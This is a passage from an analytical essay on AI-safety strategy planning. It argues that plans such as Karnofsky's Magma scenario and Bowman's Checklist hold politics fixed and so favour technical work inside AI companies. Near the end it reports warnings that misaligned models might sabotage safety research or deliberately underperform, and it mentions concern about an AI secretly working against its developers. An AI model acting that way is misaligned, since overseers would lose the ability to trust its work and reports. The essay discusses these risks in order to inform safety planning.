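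Companies also choose whether to disclose what they have built. One that expects officials to take over its laboratory may stay quiet, while one that expects a contract will announce early. Governments might therefore seem friendlier to the companies that come forward than they would be to Magma if its leaders felt obliged to report a dangerous system whatever the response.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggests turning such conditions into commitments. People who disagree about AI would agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, and commit to taking a slowdown much more seriously if enough of them occur. Someone who gives the triggers a 2% chance and thinks a slowdown would do 100 units of harm expects only 2 units of harm from agreeing, so a small concession might be enough to win that person over. Mowshowitz likes the idea but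 asks who would make the agreement and why anyone would honor it, since AI developers have already passed several supposed red lines with little reaction.

### Four answers to one question

| Method | Response to a company that says it is a year away | What limits the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plans sorted by will | Anything from a race to a shutdown, with a plan for each | Doesn't show which response will come |
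| Scenarios | In *AI 2027*, a joint committee after a leak; in Plan A, a deal with China after an election | The writers choose the politics |
| Games | What officials would ask for and what they might overlook | The players bear no consequences |
| Conditional forecasts | A probability for a response defined in advance | Few precedents, and effects are hard to separate from causes |

In both scenarios, a public event rather than a company's warning prompts the government to act. Officials in *AI 2027* have been briefed for months before the leak forces them to respond, and in Plan A the election prompts the response. If the scenarios are right about this, Magma should not count on a private warning to produce a response, and should plan for what happens when its evidence becomes public.

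A conditional forecast comes closest to answering the question directly, and even a rough probability is often enough to test an assumption about government that a plan depends on. But forecasters can only estimate the responses that somebody has thought to list. A planner who asked them to divide 100% among the five plans above would leave out a government takeover of the companies, the option that the AI Futures Project's reader found missing. Running a game before writing the questions might bring up responses like that one, but either way the list should include "something else".

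## Whether fixed politics tilts plans toward technical work inside AI companies

When a plan treats competitors, voters and governments as fixed, it leaves readers only things inside the company to improve. This could tilt the plan toward technical work even if the planner never concluded that technical work mattered most.

Suppose things go well only if Magma's systems are safe (probability *s*) and nobody else's system causes a catastrophe (probability *g*). If the two are independent, the overall chance is *s* × *g*. With *s* at 80% and *g* at 40%, it is 32%. Raising *s* by ten points would bring it to 36%, and raising *g* by ten points would bring it to 40%. A planner who holds *g* fixed would not consider raising it, even though that helps more in this example.

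Fixing *g* at an optimistic value causes a different error. If the planner assumes that a body like IAIA already works well and sets *g* at 90%, ten more points of *s* seem to add nine points to the overall chance, when they really add four. These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out Karnofsky's hope that Magma could use safe AI to defend against other people's unsafe AI, which would make technical work worth more.

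### What Karnofsky recommended in 2022

The table sorts the main recommendations in Karnofsky's posts on alignment and deployment.

| Kind of action | Before the decisive period | During it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Demonstrate unintended behavior early, improve tests, make AI resist misuse | Align the system, have AI systems check one another |
| Company policy | Tighten security, limit the spread of exciting results, spend more on safety than the products need | Delay deployment, audit the company's own work |
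| Between companies | Draw up legal terms for sharing information with trusted competitors | Make deals or merge, share safety methods |
| Governments and IAIA | Work out how to monitor projects, train experts, build relationships | Monitor projects, shut down dangerous ones, suppress dangerous AI worldwide |

Only one row is technical, and Karnofsky explicitly rejected the view that alignment is a purely technical problem, so the charge that he leaves nothing to do outside the lab is false.

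A weaker version of the charge is better supported. A donor who read his alignment and deployment posts would learn much more about what technical work to fund than what policy work to fund. The alignment post covers training methods, tests and ways for AI systems to supervise one another, and says how each might fail. He describes the deployment post as very high-level, and he doesn't rank Magma's or IAIA's priorities there because the ranking would depend too much on the details.

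Karnofsky also postponed some of the political work. He thought people should arguably have started working toward something like IAIA already, but he advised against pushing for an actual regulatory body in 2022. First he wanted frameworks for monitoring AI projects around the world and judging how dangerous a system is, as well as experts who could combine information from several companies and whom both companies and governments would trust. His reasoning resembles Kingdon's, since he expected a policy to pass more easily if specialists had worked out the details and governments already employed people who understood them.

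This order of work is sensible, but the only condition he set for moving on was progress on the groundwork. His advice does not cover what to do if public alarm made it possible to pass legislation before the groundwork was ready. Someone who let politics vary would have had to plan for that case.

### Lifland and Siegmann's estimates

In late 2022, the forecaster Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, and the researcher Charlotte Siegmann published a response to the alignment post. Lifland estimated that Magma had a 25% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its future. Siegmann estimated 56%. Each also gave a range where they thought their estimate would probably end up after a few months of full-time work on the question. Lifland's range was 10% to 50%, and Siegmann's was 42% to 78%.

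Lifland added up the probabilities of the ways Magma might succeed. He gave 10% to unforeseen theoretical insights, and 5% each to a general theory of how intelligent agents work, a patchwork of practical techniques that turns out to be enough, and methods for finding a model's goals inside it and redirecting them.

Siegmann began with a 10% to 60% chance that AI would do what its operators intend without months of extra work. If it would not, she gave Magma a 50% chance of having advanced AI assistants to help. She thought it would succeed 50% to 90% of the time with them and 10% of the time without them. The middle of each range gives

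0.35 + 0.65 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 61%,

and her own calculation, which used the whole ranges, gave 56%.

Neither calculation has a term for what rivals, voters or governments do, so their actions affect the estimates only through the scenario's conditions. Lifland said he might be significantly more pessimistic if Magma were less cautious or had less than six months. The estimates therefore describe how likely Magma's work is to succeed, assuming political conditions have already allowed it time.

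Lifland and Siegmann also estimated how much extra effort would help. They found it easier to imagine losing people than gaining them, so they asked how much the risk would rise if half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. They used the answer as a rough guide to the effect of doubling the effort. They measured the rise as a share of the chance of success, so an increase in risk from 20% to 25% counts as 5/80, or 6.25%. Lifland's answer was 3% and Siegmann's was 0.4%, which come to about 0.75 and 0.2 percentage points when applied to their own forecasts for Magma.

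These small numbers don't show whether the next person should work on technical problems or on politics, because "people working on AI risk" includes both. But Lifland's explanation depends on holding politics fixed. He thought that success depends mostly on how hard alignment is, which nobody controls. If a treaty gave Magma ten years instead of one, it might solve versions of the alignment problem that it couldn't solve in a year, and political work would have more effect than his estimate implies.

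They asked other researchers to test the scenario's assumptions, including what Magma should do if it were a government. They also suspected that a delay of 6 to 24 months might be one of the less likely cases. Magma might have more than two years if companies cooperate, and less than six months if they compete and spy on one another. If 3 months and 36 months were equally likely, the average would be 19.5 months, which is inside Karnofsky's range even though neither outcome is. With 3 months, Magma could use only existing tools, while with 36 it could attempt new research.

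### Later plans

Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* (2024) about what a company like his would have to do. He assumes that transformative AI will probably arrive this decade in a business, policy and cultural setting "not wildly different from today", which restates Karnofsky's assumption. By a rough count, seven of the first thirteen goals in his chapter on preparation are research or testing. Five are company policy, such as protecting model weights. Only one, helping society withstand threats such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, mainly concerns the outside world.

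One of the company-policy goals turned out to depend on competitors. Bowman wanted Anthropic's safety policy to show other developers that a company could stay near the frontier and still be demonstrably safe. At the time, the policy included the pause pledge that Anthropic later dropped under competitive pressure.

A reader who commented on *The Checklist* wanted much more effort to go into buying time. In this reader's plan, developers would first build AI systems that people could trust as much as well-regarded human experts, and would then have more than three years before competition forced them to build anything much more capable.

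Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) what developers should do if AI could replace a leading AI researcher within a few years. At a minimum, he wanted them to keep their model weights secure and ensure that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research was not secretly working against them. A company could carry out nearly all of his priorities itself, including monitoring its models and keeping their reasoning readable.

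Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) is also a plan for a company, but it gives politics a larger role. He thinks that before AI greatly accelerates research, a responsible developer should spend most of its safety resources on raising awareness of the risks, preparing to get safety research out of AI systems, and preparing extreme security. One of his target outcomes is a long, coordinated pause.

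Barnett and Scher let politics vary from the start, sorting about 400 research questions by four possible responses to advanced AI. They don't expect the present light regulation to last, because they find it hard to imagine governments staying out once private AI affects national security. They accept that there is too little political will for a halt now, so they want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide if governments later decide to. Their employer, MIRI, began as a technical research group and turned toward policy in 2023.

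These five plans are consistent with the claim that holding politics fixed tilts plans toward technical work, since the plan that varies politics most covers work inside AI labs least. But five plans are too few to establish a cause, and they differ in other ways. For example, Barnett and Scher think alignment may take decades of research. Someone who believes that will want a halt whether or not they have thought carefully about politics, while someone who expects good enough techniques within two years has more reason to concentrate on work inside the labs.

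### Other reasons for the tilt

Planners' jobs and personal ties are another possible explanation for the tilt. Bowman says that his role and background make his list lean toward technical research. Karnofsky worked for a grant-maker in 2022, but he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. People who know AI companies well are likely to think of more things for those companies to do, though this does not show that their advice is wrong.

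Technical progress is also easier to measure than political progress. Bowman expected outer safeguards, which should work even if a model is trying to do harm, to matter perhaps as much as conventional alignment in the preparation period. This was largely because it seems easier to tell whether outer safeguards are improving. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a year of briefing officials has made a good law more likely.

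Companies may also be better at technical work. Bowman writes that Anthropic lacks the expertise, authority and legitimacy to deal with AI's effects on society alone. This is a good reason for Anthropic to specialize, but a government or donor would be mistaken to copy its list of priorities.

The choice of main character may matter even more than these. Stein-Perlman (2023) describes how a strategy frame shapes which goals and roles people see as their own, and what they notice and ignore. Karnofsky says he concentrates on Magma and IAIA for simplicity, and because readers can mostly infer from them what others should do. But a planner who kept every political factor fixed and made the main character a minister would probably recommend inspections and export rules. Much of the tilt toward technical work may therefore come from asking what a company should do, and would remain even if the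 politics around the company varied.

### The case for technical work first

The best defense of the tilt is that technical work is useful under almost any political outcome. Magma needs techniques that work within a few months if companies race, and a government project that took over would need the same ones. The research would still be needed during a halt, because Barnett and Scher would lift the halt only once developers could show that further progress was safe. Plan A also depends on alignment research during its slowdown.

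Some of this work also can't be left until late. Karnofsky notes that a company can find and patch particular security flaws much faster than it can develop a secure operating system. Bowman wants tests for each level of dangerous capability to be ready one level early, since a good test takes many attempts to build.

The second argument is weaker than it looks because political capacity also takes years to build, and because many technical plans, including Bowman's, expect AI systems to do much of the safety research later. If 100 people work on alignment for the next three years, they contribute 300 person-years. If Magma's AI systems later do the work of 10,000 researchers, one extra month of delay provides about 830 person-years. Lifland thought that AI help might make a few extra years worth thousands to millions of person-years. On this view, political work that wins Magma one more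 month could be worth more than most of today's research, and AI cannot pass a law or ratify a treaty on anyone's behalf.

This calculation assumes that the AI systems doing the research are trustworthy. Researchers at Anthropic warned in 2025 that misaligned models might sabotage safety work or deliberately underperform. Developers would then have to either give up their best tools or trust them by mistake. The researchers doubted that anyone would understand alignment well enough in time to rule this out, or would know whether they did. The surviving part of the defense therefore covers research on whether people can trust AI systems to do safety research, because Magma can't hand that question to the systems it is unsure about.

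### Three recommendations retested

The recommendation to start early on ways of checking AI systems passes the ranking test, since a racing company, a national project and the negotiators of a halt would all want these methods, and nobody could produce them quickly in a crisis. Security also does well on this test, since Barnett and Scher mark research on protecting algorithmic secrets as relevant to all four of their scenarios. Politics does change which techniques come first. Monitoring tools matter most if Magma has three months, and theory becomes more worthwhile if it has decades.

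Bowman's advice that a careful company should stay close to the frontier, which he calls perhaps the top priority before transformative AI, passes less clearly. Suppose four developers are equally likely to build transformative AI first, and things go well 80% of the time if the careful one does and 60% of the time if another does. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 65%, and it falls to 60% if the careful company drops out. Now suppose a general slowdown would raise that chance to 80% whichever developer is first, but can happen only if the company's withdrawal prompts one. Dropping out is then better only if it has more than a 25% chance of prompting a slowdown.

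That seems too much to expect from one company's exit, so staying is probably right. But a planner who holds politics fixed also overlooks a third option of staying and promising to slow down if the other companies do. The company loses little if they refuse. OpenAI's quick reply to Anthropic's November delay is some evidence that rivals respond to such moves.

Karnofsky's advice not to push for a regulator yet may have been reasonable in 2022, but it fails as a standing rule because laws take years to take effect. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine the makers of general-purpose models until August 2026, more than five years later. On the same schedule, a law proposed in late 2022 would take effect in early 2028, and one proposed in December 2026 would take effect in spring 2032. European lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models after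 the bill was proposed, so the early, incomplete proposal gave them something to amend when ChatGPT made the subject urgent.

Groundwork still comes first if nobody knows what a regulator should measure. But a planner who expects transformative AI within five years cannot wait for it to be finished, and should draft the law while others develop the tests. It is easier to seek new powers for an existing agency, since agencies with legal authority have acted within weeks of an accident.
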